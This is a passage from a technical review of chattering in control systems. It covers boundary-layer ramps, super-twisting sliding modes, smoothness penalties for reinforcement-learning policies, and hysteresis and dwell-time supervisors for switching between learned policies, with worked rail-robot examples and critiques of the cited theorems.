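| 0.2 | 0.75 | Settles without overshoot | Settles without overshoot |

When φ is 0.02 and there is no delay, a robot that starts at −0.03 moves back and forth between −0.03 and 0.02 forever, as it did with a switch. Both positions lie at or beyond the ends of the ramp, so the robot never uses an intermediate speed. The thin blending zone in Fisher and colleagues' safety filter caused chatter in much the same way.

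The wider the ramp, the further a constant push holds the robot over the limit. If the push adds 0.3 metres per second to the right, the robot comes to rest where −x/φ cancels it, at x = 0.3φ. With φ = 0.1, the robot stays 3 centimetres over the limit for as long as the push lasts. An ideal switch would hold it at 0. The control engineer Liang-Wey Chang describes this loss of perfect regulation as the trade-off for continuous control, and notes that motion inside the layer is that of a first-order low-pass filter, which responds to slow changes and damps fast ones.

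Moving the whole ramp 3 centimetres to the left prevents the violation. The robot then loses 0.03 of reward per second when there is no push, compared with 0.1 for a hysteresis gap of 0.2 metres. A wide ramp also reduces the effect of sensor noise. A reading that is wrong by 0.01 metres changes the speed by 0.1 metres per second when φ is 0.1, but by 0.5 when φ is 0.02.

### Super-twisting

The super-twisting algorithm avoids the offset by adding memory. It sets the robot's speed to

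u = −k₁·√|x|·sign(x) + v, where dv/dt = −k₂·sign(x).

The jump is now in the rate at which v changes, so v is continuous. If a push holds the robot to the right of the limit, v keeps falling until it cancels the push, and the robot can rest at exactly x = 0. This is a second-order sliding mode because it holds both x and dx/dt at zero, while an ordinary sliding mode holds only x there.

*Chattering analysis of Lipschitz continuous sliding-mode controllers* (Martínez-Fuentes, Pérez Ventura and Fridman, 2020) gives conditions under which x and dx/dt both reach zero in finite time. The push can be any size but must change at a rate of at most Δ, and the gains must satisfy k₂ > Δ and k₁ > √(8(k₂ + Δ)). If the push changes by at most 0.05 metres per second each second, k₁ = 1.2 and k₂ = 0.1 are large enough.

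The robot can overshoot the limit before settling on it. If it starts 0.5 metres short with v = 0 and no push, v grows throughout the approach, as a Lagrange multiplier does while cost is too high. With the gains above, v carries the robot about 4 millimetres past the limit before unwinding, so a strict limit still needs a margin.

The guarantee also assumes that the motor responds instantly. Martínez-Fuentes and colleagues model a motor with time constant μ and look for a self-sustaining oscillation in the loop. They find that the amplitude of super-twisting's chatter grows with μ². The same calculation for a plain switch gives an amplitude proportional to μ. On the rail, with μ = 0.05 seconds, the chatter would reach about 3.2 centimetres to either side of the limit with a switch and about 2 millimetres with super-twisting. Above a time constant of about 0.9 seconds, super-twisting would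 chatter more than the switch.

Further smoothing does not always help. The square root in super-twisting is infinitely steep at x = 0, so Martínez-Fuentes and colleagues also study controllers whose output has a finite slope everywhere. In their example, one such controller chatters less than super-twisting while μ is below about 0.13 seconds, but the whole system can become unstable once μ reaches about 0.17 seconds. *Design and Application of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control* (2025) concludes that chattering in real sliding modes appears unavoidable and that engineers can only reduce it.

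Sampling also causes chatter. The simplest digital version calculates the action from the current position and holds it until the next observation. *Eigenvalue Mapping-based Discretization of the Generalized Super-Twisting Algorithm* (2022) cites a proof that this version ends in a periodic motion even when nothing disturbs the system.

An implicit version instead chooses an action that is consistent with where the machine will be at the end of the step. For the plain switch on the rail, this produces a ramp with φ = 0.05, which takes the robot to the limit in one step. *Modified Implicit Discretization of the Super-Twisting Controller* (Andritsch, Watermann and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to super-twisting. It proves, leaving out measurement noise, that once the state is close enough to the target, the remaining error is at most h²L, where h is the time step and L bounds how fast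 the push changes. With h = 0.05 and L = 0.05, that is about an eighth of a millimetre, and the error vanishes if the push stays constant.

### Smoothing a learned policy

No one chooses φ for a neural network policy, but training can favour gentler slopes. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method on which much later work builds, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). It subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

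- a temporal penalty, proportional to the difference between the actions for the current state and the next one, and
- a spatial penalty, proportional to the difference between the actions for the current state and a random state close to it.

The simplest CAPS experiment resembles the rail example. An agent observes its distance s from a target and chooses how far to move, so the ideal action is a = s, which removes the error in one step. The standard algorithm TD3 learned a policy close to a switch between two extreme actions, and the agent oscillated around the target. With CAPS, the learned policy was close to the ideal straight line.

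Mysore and colleagues report that a real drone consumed almost 80 per cent less power with CAPS than with an earlier controller that relied on carefully designed rewards. However, CAPS sometimes lowered reward. When TD3 was used to balance a simulated pendulum, CAPS cut the roughness score from 43.9 to 5.9, but average return fell from −153 to −173.

Another approach limits the slope of the network. On the rail, a ramp of half-width φ has a slope of 1/φ, so a policy with a Lipschitz constant of 10 per second can't have a ramp narrower than φ = 0.1. LipsNet enforces such a limit while the policy runs, and LipsNet++ penalises steep slopes during training and adds a frequency filter to the network. When Kwak and Hwang added their smoothness penalty, ASAP, to LipsNet, the roughness score on a hopping robot fell from 0.84 to 0.38, and average return rose from 2,798 to 3,105.

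Mysore and colleagues found that low-pass filters behaved inconsistently with neural controllers, although adding one after a finished policy looks simpler. One likely reason is delay. Suppose the rail robot observes its position continuously and uses a ramp with φ = 0.1, so that without a filter it never crosses the limit. If its speed commands then pass through a filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, its speed changes more smoothly, but it arrives at the ramp at full speed, slows down too late and overshoots the limit by 3 centimetres.

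### Recent comparisons of smoothness and reward

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares six smoothing methods on five simulated tasks, with ten training runs per setting. The table shows the paper's results for two walking robots trained with PPO.

| Method | Hopper: return | Hopper: roughness | Walker: return | Walker: roughness |
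|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,658 | 1.16 | 3,510 | 1.68 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.47 | 3,626 | 0.51 |
| L2C2 | 2,704 | 1.50 | 3,342 | 1.74 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,309 | 0.58 | 3,384 | 0.63 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.44 | 3,754 | 0.49 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 0.54 | 2,344 | 0.99 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.22 | 4,071 | 0.41 |

CATS, Ahn and colleagues' own method, keeps only the temporal penalty of CAPS and raises its weight steadily from zero during training, so that the agent can learn to earn reward before it has to act smoothly. It cut roughness by 63 per cent on average across all tasks and both training algorithms. Some of its lead may come from tuning, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but used existing settings for the other methods.

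Their explanation is that limiting the network's slope restricts the policy in every direction, including those where it needs to react quickly. A temporal penalty acts only along the paths the agent takes. It still affects neighbouring states somewhat, since two states that can lead to the same next state both have to match the action chosen there. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the actions in two such states is at most twice the temporal penalty.

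The smoothing weakens when sensors are noisy. Ahn and colleagues tested this on the hopping robot trained with SAC by adding errors of up to half of each sensor reading's usual variation. The roughness score with CATS rose from 0.26 to 1.43, but stayed below the unsmoothed policy's 2.50 under the same noise.

*POISE* (2026) traces some of the roughness to the critic, the network that estimates the long-run value of each action and guides the policy's training. If the estimated value has two peaks of similar height, a small change of state can make the other peak the higher one, and the preferred action jumps. Smoothing the policy leaves the peaks in place. On a single peak, the preferred action moves by approximately

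Δa ≈ u/B,

where u is the change in the value's slope from one state to the next and B is how sharply the value curves at the peak. With u = 0.2, the action moves by 0.1 if B is 2, but by 1 if B is 0.2. The agent loses about u²/(2B) in estimated value if it keeps its old action, and the method penalises a version of this quantity when it trains the critic.

With TD3 on six tasks, this reduced roughness by an average factor of 5.9, compared with 2.2 for the next best method and less than 2 for every method that smoothed only the policy. Return fell by 11 per cent on the hopping robot and rose by 14 per cent on a four-legged one. These results used a penalty weight chosen for each task using the test runs. A single weight fixed in advance reduced roughness slightly more, by an average factor of 6.2, but lowered return on four tasks.

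The smoother policies also tolerated delay better on the hopping robot, as a wider ramp does on the rail. *POISE* reports that when observations arrived one step late, their return rose by 2 per cent, while the other methods' return fell by 31 to 57 per cent. On the walking robot, their return fell by 24 per cent, within the other methods' range of 11 to 43 per cent.

Smoothness penalties can also work on complex robots. In *Athena-WBC*, adding the CAPS penalty to the policy's training objective reduced the humanoid's high-frequency ratio from 0.063 to 0.011, and adding Grad-CAPS reduced it to 0.007. The policy trained with CAPS also tracked the reference motion most accurately.

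The benchmark tasks in *POISE* and in the studies by Ahn and colleagues and by Kwak and Hwang have no cost limits. The results therefore don't show how smoothing behaves at an active constraint, where the limit stops the agent from earning more reward.

The rail example suggests one difficulty. Without smoothing, a penalty factor λ just above 1 is enough to turn the robot back at the limit. A smoothed policy can't turn back so abruptly, so it has to slow down early or run over the limit. When λ is 1.1, the robot loses 1 in reward per second for each metre it stays short of the limit, but each metre beyond the limit reduces its net reward by only 0.1 per second. A policy trained with a smoothness penalty would then favour running over the limit, and the designers would need a much larger λ to prevent it.

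### Filtered control barrier functions

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, build the smoothing into the safety calculation instead. An ordinary barrier filter chooses the action u afresh at every step, so nothing stops u from jumping. Their method treats the action as part of the machine's state and lets it change only gradually, for example through the low-pass filter

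du/dt = (ν − u)/τ.

At each step, the safety filter now chooses ν, the input to the low-pass filter, so that the smoothed action u continues to satisfy the barrier condition. The controller therefore accounts for the low-pass filter's lag, which it would not do if the filter were added to a finished policy.

Further conditions keep u between its minimum and maximum and limit how fast it can change:

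−κ·(u − u_min) ≤ du/dt ≤ κ·(u_max − u).

The action therefore never changes faster than κ times its full range. For the rail robot with κ = 5 per second, that is 10 metres per second squared. A robot at full speed needs at least 0.14 seconds to stop and travels about 6 centimetres in that time, so the filter has to start slowing it at least that far from the limit.

This bound concerns change over time, not change between neighbouring states, and it doesn't rule out oscillation. Liu and colleagues note that small oscillations may remain. The combined guarantee of safety and smoothness also depends on several assumptions:

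- The system starts in a state and with an action that satisfy all the conditions.
- At every moment, some ν satisfies the safety condition and the limits on the action together.
- ν is itself Lipschitz continuous.
- The model of the machine is correct, and the filter enforces the conditions continuously.

The assumption about ν is hard to justify, because an optimiser chooses ν at each step just as an ordinary barrier filter chooses u. Liu and colleagues point out that an optimiser's output need not be Lipschitz, so their safety proof has the same gap for ν that the ordinary filter's has for u. The rate limit on u is more robust, since it holds whenever the inequalities above do.

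They tested the method in simulation on a vehicle that had to drive around a circular obstacle. For comparison, they added a penalty on changes in the action to an ordinary barrier filter. The penalty barely smoothed the action. With it, the filter could find actions that met all its conditions when the vehicle started at an angle of 30 degrees, but at 15 degrees it no longer could. The new method could still find such actions at 15 degrees, and it produced the smoothest action. The test involved an active safety limit, but it used a hand-designed controller in one simple scene.

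### When a smooth policy has to take neither route

A continuous rule suits the rail because the best action at the limit is to stand still, which is halfway between driving left and driving right. Such a rule can fail when a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because the action halfway between those two is to drive straight into the obstacle.

Suppose the robot moves forward at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle 2 metres away that extends 0.5 metres to either side of the centre line. It also moves sideways, away from the centre line, at a speed of y/φ, capped at 1 metre per second, where y is its distance from the centre line. With φ = 0.5, it hits the obstacle if it starts within about 9 millimetres of the centre line. With φ = 0.25, that distance shrinks to about 0.2 millimetres, but if the robot starts at exactly y = 0, it drives straight into the obstacle however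 small φ is.

Milnor's theorem, which explained why the dog's choice between left and right has to jump, also rules out a smooth rule that brings every starting point around an obstacle to one target. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu et al., 2024) proves a similar result for memoryless policies, which choose the action from the current state alone, when the robot has limited time to reach a goal region. A ring of starting positions around an obstacle is like an elastic band. If the policy and the robot's dynamics are both Lipschitz continuous, neighbouring starting points stay connected as the robots move, so the band stretches and shifts but never tears. If every robot reached a goal region without a hole in it and none collided, the band could then shrink to a point inside that region. It would have come off the obstacle without crossing it, which is impossible.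 At least one starting position must therefore lead to a collision or fail to reach the goal in time.

Despite the theorem, a continuous policy can be safe around some obstacles. If all the robots start on one side of the obstacle, the policy can send every one of them round to the left. Zou and colleagues prove that it can't also match the best plan if that plan sends some robots left and others right, so it stays safe but earns less reward.

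Ordinary training curves may not show the problem. Zou and colleagues used two standard algorithms, SAC and DSAC, to train a simulated car to drive around an obstacle. One of the continuous policies earned high returns and appeared to satisfy the constraint, because random tests almost never placed the car in the dangerous band, which was less than a centimetre wide. Near the centre of the road, both continuous policies steered almost straight ahead. On a real wheeled robot, the continuous policy avoided the obstacle from either side but hit it from the centre.

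Their solution restores the jump by having the network propose several actions, each with a probability. The robot carries out the most probable one, so its choice can change abruptly from left to right. This policy avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. But the centre line is now a repelling surface, so sensor errors can make the robot waver as it approaches the obstacle.

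Storing the chosen route in memory removes the conflict. The robot can then steer smoothly along that route, and hysteresis can stop the wavering, as it did for the point on the circle. Two robots at the same position may steer in opposite directions if they have stored different routes, which cannot happen under a deterministic memoryless policy.

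## Hysteresis and timers around learned policies

If a robot stores its choice of route, a small sensor error doesn't have to change that choice. Researchers have tested this on reinforcement learning agents, first with hysteresis and later with a timer. Most tests are simulations in which an agent chooses between routes or targets while noise repeatedly disturbs the choice.

*Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) explains that even a tiny amount of noise can widen the very thin set of starting points from which a smooth controller fails near an obstacle.

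### Two policies that failed from one starting point

In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) demonstrated the problem on two simple tasks. The first closely resembles Sontag's example of a point on a circle. The action sets the point's speed and direction, and the reward falls steadily with the point's angle from its target. PPO learned much the same rule as in that example, reversing direction at the position opposite the target. With measurement noise of 0.1 on a circle of radius 1, the point reached the target from two starts on either side of the opposite position. When it started at the opposite position, it was still stuck nearby after four seconds, although at full speed it could have reached the target in little more than three.

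In the second task, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed and chooses among five sideways speeds to steer around an obstacle and reach a target behind it. De Priester and colleagues used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Under the same amount of noise, the vehicle cleared the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the centre line, but crashed when it started on the centre line.

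### Retraining on overlapping regions

Their remedy, HyRL, builds hysteresis around an existing training algorithm:

1. Train a policy in the usual way and find its critical points, from which tiny changes of state lead to motion in opposite directions.
2. Divide the states into two regions that meet at the critical points, one for each direction.
3. Extend each region past the critical points by running its policy backwards in time. On the circle, the extension covers the states on the far side from which the policy would reach the critical point within half a second.
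4. Train a new policy on each extended region, starting from the original one.
5. At run time, keep the current policy until the measured state leaves its region, then switch to the other.

On the circle, each region extends about 23 degrees past the critical point, so the two overlap by about 47 degrees. Inside the overlap, the point keeps moving in the same direction. Retraining also makes learning easier, because each new network has to learn only one direction instead of approximating a jump between opposite actions, as the original network had to.

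De Priester and colleagues tested HyRL from five starting points on each task, running each start once with each policy active at the beginning. HyRL reached the target every time, under the same noise that trapped the PPO policy and made the DQN policy crash.

De Priester and colleagues recommend an overlap wider than the size of the noise, but if errors can go either way, the overlap has to be more than twice the largest error, as with the hysteresis gap on the rail. Suppose the vehicle is in the middle of an overlap 0.11 wide, 0.055 from each edge. An error of 0.1 to one side makes it appear to have left one region, and an error of 0.1 to the other side makes it appear to have left the other, so noise alone can keep switching the policy. Preventing this requires an overlap of more than 0.2. The circle's overlap, about 0.8 radians, is easily wide enough. For the vehicle, they infer only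 that the overlap is at least 0.11, so the successful runs don't establish a margin against every noise pattern with errors of up to 0.1.

### Many obstacles

A later version, *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024), handles any number of obstacles, provided they are far enough apart that the vehicle sees only one at a time. The vehicle controls its forward speed and turning, and observes its distance from the target, its heading error and a small overhead image of its surroundings.

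The method finds critical points by simulation. It starts the vehicle from pairs of nearby states and checks whether the two paths diverge, then repeats the search with closer pairs around the points it has found. A classifier turns the results into two overlapping regions, and PPO trains one policy to pass the obstacle clockwise and another to pass it anticlockwise. Leaving the assigned region incurs the same penalty as hitting the obstacle. Training uses a single obstacle, and a change of coordinates extends the result to other obstacles.

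At run time, the vehicle stores both its direction and the obstacle it is currently avoiding. The choice of obstacle needs hysteresis too, because if the vehicle always responded to the nearest one, noise could make it alternate between two that were equally near. The areas assigned to neighbouring obstacles therefore overlap as well.

The tests used one course with eight obstacles and one with ten, each without noise and with three combinations of position and heading noise. An ordinary PPO agent got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starts without noise and from many more with it. Zou and colleagues' theorem gives reason to expect the noise-free failures from a continuous policy. MultiHyRL reached the target from every start in every setting, though its route was usually slightly longer in the noise-free runs.

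The noise in these tests changed sign at every decision, which is close to the worst pattern for an agent on a boundary. However, the noise perturbed the vehicle's estimated position and heading, with the image shifted to match, and the tests did not include blurred or corrupted images.

### Critical states between several policies

HyRL has to locate the critical points before it can build the overlaps. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (De Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) replaces the overlaps with a timer for problems where those points are hard to find in advance.

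Their supervisor chooses among a set of policies. For each policy q, a neural network has learned a value function V_q(z), the long-run discounted reward expected from state z if the agent follows q from then on. The simplest supervisor is greedy. At every decision, it picks the policy with the highest value in the measured state.

A critical state is one in which two policies, 1 and 2, meet three conditions:

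- V₁ and V₂ are equal, and no other policy has a higher value.
- Each value rises while its own policy is running.
- Each value falls while the other policy is running.

Together, the last two conditions mean that the active policy's lead grows as it runs. The boundary is therefore a repelling surface.

De Priester and Sanfelice illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line and may settle at either −1 or +1. One policy sets the agent's velocity to −1 − z and the other to 1 − z, where z is its position. Both policies are fixed formulas, so only the value functions are learned. The supervisor chooses a policy every 0.05 seconds. Without noise, the agent reached a target from every start they tried. With an error of 0.3 that changed sign at every decision, an agent that started near 0 stayed there under the greedy supervisor.

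### A dwell time that depends on a prediction

The timer-based supervisor also begins by picking the policy with the highest value. It then uses a noise-free model to predict the agent's path under that policy, and looks for the first time η at which some other policy p would be clearly better:

(V_p − V_q) / (|V_q| + ϵ) ≥ μ.

The formula uses the values at the predicted state, ϵ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and μ is the required relative advantage. If the current policy's predicted value is −0.50 and μ is 0.1, another policy must reach about −0.45. The absolute value matters here because the values in these tasks are negative.

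That time becomes the dwell time, up to a maximum that the designer sets. If no policy becomes clearly better by then, the supervisor uses the maximum. It resets the timer to zero at each switch and can switch again only when the dwell time has passed and the current policy no longer has the highest value.

The threshold μ affects only the length of the wait. After the wait, any measured advantage triggers a switch, so the agent must by then have moved far enough from the critical state that noise does not reverse the comparison.

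With a timer maximum of 0.5 seconds and μ = 0.1, the agent on the line reached a target from every start that de Priester and Sanfelice tested with noise of 0.3. The timer also removed some rapid switching near −1.5 and +1.5. This switching had not prevented the agent from reaching a target, because both policies move it in the same direction there.

### The theorem and its assumptions

De Priester and Sanfelice prove that the supervisor brings the agent to one of the targets and tolerates some nonzero amount of noise. The theorem assumes that

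- the value functions are continuous,
- the policies and the system's dynamics are Lipschitz continuous,
- each policy, used alone, brings every starting state to its own target set and keeps it there, and
- each value function is highest on that policy's target set and falls strictly as the distance from the set increases.

The argument against rapid switching resembles the one for hysteresis between error scores. Just after a switch, no other policy has a higher value than the new one. The values change continuously along the predicted path, so another policy needs some time to gain a relative advantage of μ, and the dwell time is therefore always positive.

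The final assumption is demanding, and the two-target example doesn't satisfy it. The reward there depends on the distance to the nearer target, and the discount factor of 0.9 per decision makes the first half-second count most. Under the policy that drives to −1, a run starting at +1 begins on a target, so its total penalty is about a quarter smaller than that of a run starting at 0, even though +1 is twice as far from −1. The value function therefore doesn't fall steadily with distance from −1. The theorem doesn't cover this example, so the successful runs are evidence only for the starts and the noise pattern tested.

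### How much noise a dwell time tolerates

The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the noise margin. A positive time between switches rules out infinitely fast switching, but the agent could still oscillate slowly forever.

For the agent on the line, a short calculation gives the margin. Near the centre, the prediction finds no better policy, so the dwell time δ is simply the maximum. Suppose the agent is at a distance a to the right of 0, and an error makes it appear to be on the left. The supervisor selects the policy for −1, and after t seconds the agent is at

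z = −1 + (1 + a)·e^(−t).

If it has reached exactly −a when the dwell time ends, an error in the other direction can send it back, and the cycle repeats. Setting z to −a at time δ gives

a = (1 − e^(−δ)) / (1 + e^(−δ)) = tanh(δ/2).

Errors smaller than tanh(δ/2) can't trap the agent, because after one wrong choice it travels too far past the centre for an error of that size to put it back on the wrong side.

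De Priester and Sanfelice give the agent a speed limit of 1, but the policy formulas exceed it whenever the agent is heading for the target on the other side of the centre. Their plots show speeds of up to 4, which suggests that the simulations did not apply the limit. The table shows the margin with and without the limit. With the limit, the margin a satisfies δ = a − ln(1 − a).

| Dwell time δ (s) | Noise margin, speed from the formula | Noise margin, speed capped at 1 |
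|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.149 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.234 |
| 0.62 | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.433 |

The first row is for the greedy supervisor, which can switch at every decision. To tolerate noise of 0.3 in the worst case, the supervisor needs a dwell time of about 0.62 seconds, or 0.66 with the speed limit, so the 0.5 seconds in the experiment is too short.

This is consistent with the simulations, because a handful of test starts could easily miss the narrow range of starts from which the agent can stay trapped. With a dwell time of 0.5 seconds and noise of 0.3, that range is about 0.15 to 0.30 from the centre, and the agent can stay trapped only if the first reading puts it on the wrong side. From a start closer to the centre, the first wrong choice carries the agent more than 0.30 past the centre, where noise can no longer put the reading on the wrong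 side.

De Priester and Sanfelice's guideline for choosing the maximum dwell time is too lenient here. It requires this time to exceed the size of the noise divided by the highest speed, which is 0.3 seconds for noise of 0.3 and a speed limit of 1. But a dwell time of 0.3 seconds is long enough only for noise of about 0.15, because the agent has to cross the whole band in which errors can affect the choice. With noise of 0.3, that band extends 0.3 to each side of the centre.

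Hysteresis with thresholds 0.3 on either side of the centre would tolerate errors of up to 0.3 at any speed, as it does for the point on the circle. But the designer would have to know where the centre was, and the timer is meant to make that unnecessary.

Random noise is less harmful than these worst-case patterns, and *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) deliberately adds noise to help a smooth controller leave points where it would otherwise get stuck. Alternating noise is still a useful test because an opponent that could tamper with the sensors might produce it.

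### Four targets and a fixed timer

The second test of the timer-based supervisor used four targets on a plane, with one policy for each. De Priester and Sanfelice added bumps to the reward so that the shortest route was not always the best. This made the boundaries between the policies' regions irregular and hard to predict. They compared three supervisors, each without noise and with alternating errors of 0.1 in both coordinates:

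| Supervisor | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy | Chattered and sometimes failed to reach a target. At least one start led to chattering even without noise. |
| Fixed dwell time | Reached a target from most starts, but the agent could become trapped between two regions. |
| Predicted dwell time (μ = 0.15, at most 0.5 s) | Reached a target from every start tested. |

The fixed dwell time equaled the third supervisor's maximum, so the difference came from the prediction. During a fixed dwell time, the agent can move well into a region where another policy is better, and it can then move back during the next one. The predicted dwell time ends sooner when the model predicts that another policy will soon be clearly better.

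The greedy supervisor chattered even without noise. A repelling surface wouldn't cause this, so the irregular values probably created an attracting boundary, where each policy led into the region in which the other had the higher value. The timer freed the agent there too. Unlike at a limit, however, either policy would have brought the agent to a target if the supervisor had kept to it long enough.

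### Switching on real machines

Few hardware tests combine learned policies with switching. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) ran two separately trained policies on a real cart with a hinged pole, one to swing the pole up and one to balance it. The controller switches to the balancing policy when the pole is near the top, and can switch back to the swing-up policy after a large disturbance.

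The serious oscillation came from the first swing-up policy, not from the handoff. The policy worked in a noise-free simulation, but on the real cart its commands twice swung between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Hysteresis between the two policies could not have protected the wheel, because only one policy was in control during the voltage reversals. After this failure, Xu and Tran put a low-pass filter on the policy's output during training and gradually increased the variation in the simulated machine's properties. The resulting policy delivered enough energy for the handoff in every experiment.

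The largest machine in these tests is a 6,000-kilogram wheeled robot. In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) let a learned policy, which is a lookup table rather than a neural network, drive it towards a goal. Every 50 milliseconds, a supervisor checks a quantity V, which is never negative and is zero at the goal. If the latest learned action did not lower V by enough, a conventional recovery controller takes over.

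This check comes after the action, so V may already have risen, which Shahna and colleagues call a "debt". Waiting for a fixed time would not necessarily reverse the rise, and V could end up higher after each switch to recovery and back. Their supervisor therefore returns control only after V has fallen by at least δ_R from its value at the takeover. The robot must also be in a suitable state and have spent a minimum time in recovery.

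If a learned action can never create a debt larger than Δ, and δ_R is larger than Δ, each round trip lowers V by at least δ_R − Δ. For example, suppose V is 10 at the first takeover, δ_R is 2 and Δ is 1.5. V is then at least 0.5 lower at each later takeover than at the one before, so there can be at most 20 more. Under further conditions on the model and both controllers, the paper proves that the robot switches controllers only finitely many times and reaches its goal.

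In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached the goal every time with the debt rule and 18 times without it, with the supervisor stopping the other two runs under a separate rule. In 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, the recovery controller took over eight times, and the robot met the conditions for returning to the learned policy each time. These numbers are small, and Shahna and colleagues did not verify the theorem's conditions for the real robot. The trials show that the mechanism can run on a heavy machine, but they don't prove that it will always stop switching.

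Hysteresis is less clearly necessary in systems that already have a verified backup controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) extends the Simplex design to several backup controllers. It leaves open whether returning control to the high-performance controller needs hysteresis, because the backups' large safe regions may prevent chattering without it.

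### Fixed dwell times and unknown models

A fixed dwell time is easier to analyse than a predicted one. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) combines it with a learning rule that gradually favours the controllers that have performed best. A filter then keeps each chosen controller for at least τ time steps. The state stays bounded, whatever sequence of controllers the learning rule proposes, if

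τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ).

Here κ limits how much the state can grow at first under any one controller, and ρ is the factor by which that limit shrinks at each step. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the wait must be at least 14 steps. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) obtains a guaranteed dwell time from a hysteresis band whose width can vary with the state.

These results require stable controllers and known constants, and the timer-based supervisor also needs a model that can predict the agent's path. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) plans switches under a minimum dwell time without knowing the system's dynamics at the start. The method is for linear systems, so it doesn't cover a neural network policy on a machine with nonlinear dynamics.

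### Agents pressed against a cost limit

The tests of HyRL and the timer-based supervisor mainly concern repelling boundaries, but the rail robot's limit is an attracting one. It is not a critical state in de Priester and Sanfelice's sense, because the advantage of driving right shrinks as the robot drives right towards it, whereas at a critical state the active policy's advantage would grow. Also, neither of the robot's modes has a target at which it would settle.

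A predicted dwell time could also let the robot drive past the limit, as a fixed one did. The dwell would end only when driving left had become better by the fraction μ, which happens beyond the limit. A smaller μ would reduce the overshoot but make the robot switch more often.

Obstacle avoidance involves a constraint, but hysteresis only stops noise from reversing the choice between left and right. The policy for the chosen side determines how closely the vehicle passes the obstacle. If a steep penalty makes that policy chatter along the obstacle's edge, hysteresis will not prevent it, because the vehicle chatters without changing sides.

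Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested switching under an actual cost limit. Their method, CAPS, learns from a fixed set of recorded data. In its simplest form it trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. It also learns Q_c(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s. At every time step, it keeps only the proposed actions for which

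cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost limit for the episode. It then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. The limit can change after deployment without retraining.

De Priester and Sanfelice list CAPS among the methods that impose a fixed minimum time between switches, but CAPS selects a policy again at every time step, so its only minimum is one step. It also uses the same threshold for switching in both directions, so it has no hysteresis. If the reward-maximising policy keeps approaching a hazard when little of the budget is left, CAPS could alternate between the two policies much as a safety filter does.

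It guarantees an expected total cost of at most κ + Tε if the estimates of future cost are exact and the limit κ is achievable from the start. T is the number of steps, and ε bounds how much the lowest achievable future cost can vary between the possible outcomes of one action. In a deterministic task, ε is zero and the limit holds exactly. In a 1,000-step task with ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by up to 10.

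Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 simulated tasks, with three limits on cumulative cost for each. The better of two versions kept its average cost within the limit on 34 tasks, compared with 19 for the best competing method. With much tighter limits, it did so on only 18. The main results cover reward and cost but not the number of switches, so they don't show whether the agent oscillated near hazards, or whether a dwell time or a second threshold would have reduced any oscillation without raising the cost.

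## Switches, tolerance bands and ramps inside training

Hysteresis and timers act while a machine is running. A training algorithm can also switch, between updates that improve reward and updates that reduce cost. This switching doesn't wear out hardware, but it can make average cost swing around the limit from one update to the next.

### Reward steps and cost steps

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, proposed a rule that does without a Lagrange multiplier. The name stands for constraint-rectified policy optimization. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the policy's average cost J_C and compares it with d + η, the cost limit plus a small tolerance:

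- If J_C is at most d + η, the update raises reward and ignores cost.
- If J_C is above d + η, the update lowers cost and ignores reward.

When reward and cost conflict, reward steps raise the cost above the threshold and cost steps bring it back below. The threshold is therefore an attracting switching surface, like the limit on the rail, but in policy space.

Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, explain informally that alternating between reward and cost steps approximates a single weighted update, in which cost has a weight of λ*/(1 + λ*) and λ* is the optimal multiplier. If λ* is 3, about three in four updates are cost steps. Rapid switching between two directions acts like one direction in between, as in Filippov's average, so CRPO gets the effect of the optimal multiplier without calculating it. CRPO also avoids a multiplier's lag,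 because it can return to reward steps as soon as the estimated cost is back within the tolerance.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, with high probability, both the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are at most a constant times 1/√T, provided η shrinks at the same rate. Halving this bound takes four times as many updates, and each update takes about four times as much work to estimate future rewards and costs. For a two-layer neural network, the bound has an extra term proportional to 1 over the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that term takes a network 256 times as wide.

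The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those on which the algorithm took a reward step. All of those had an estimated cost of at most d + η, so the draw excludes every policy whose estimated cost was higher. The last policy could still exceed that threshold, and the theorem does not rule out oscillation throughout training.

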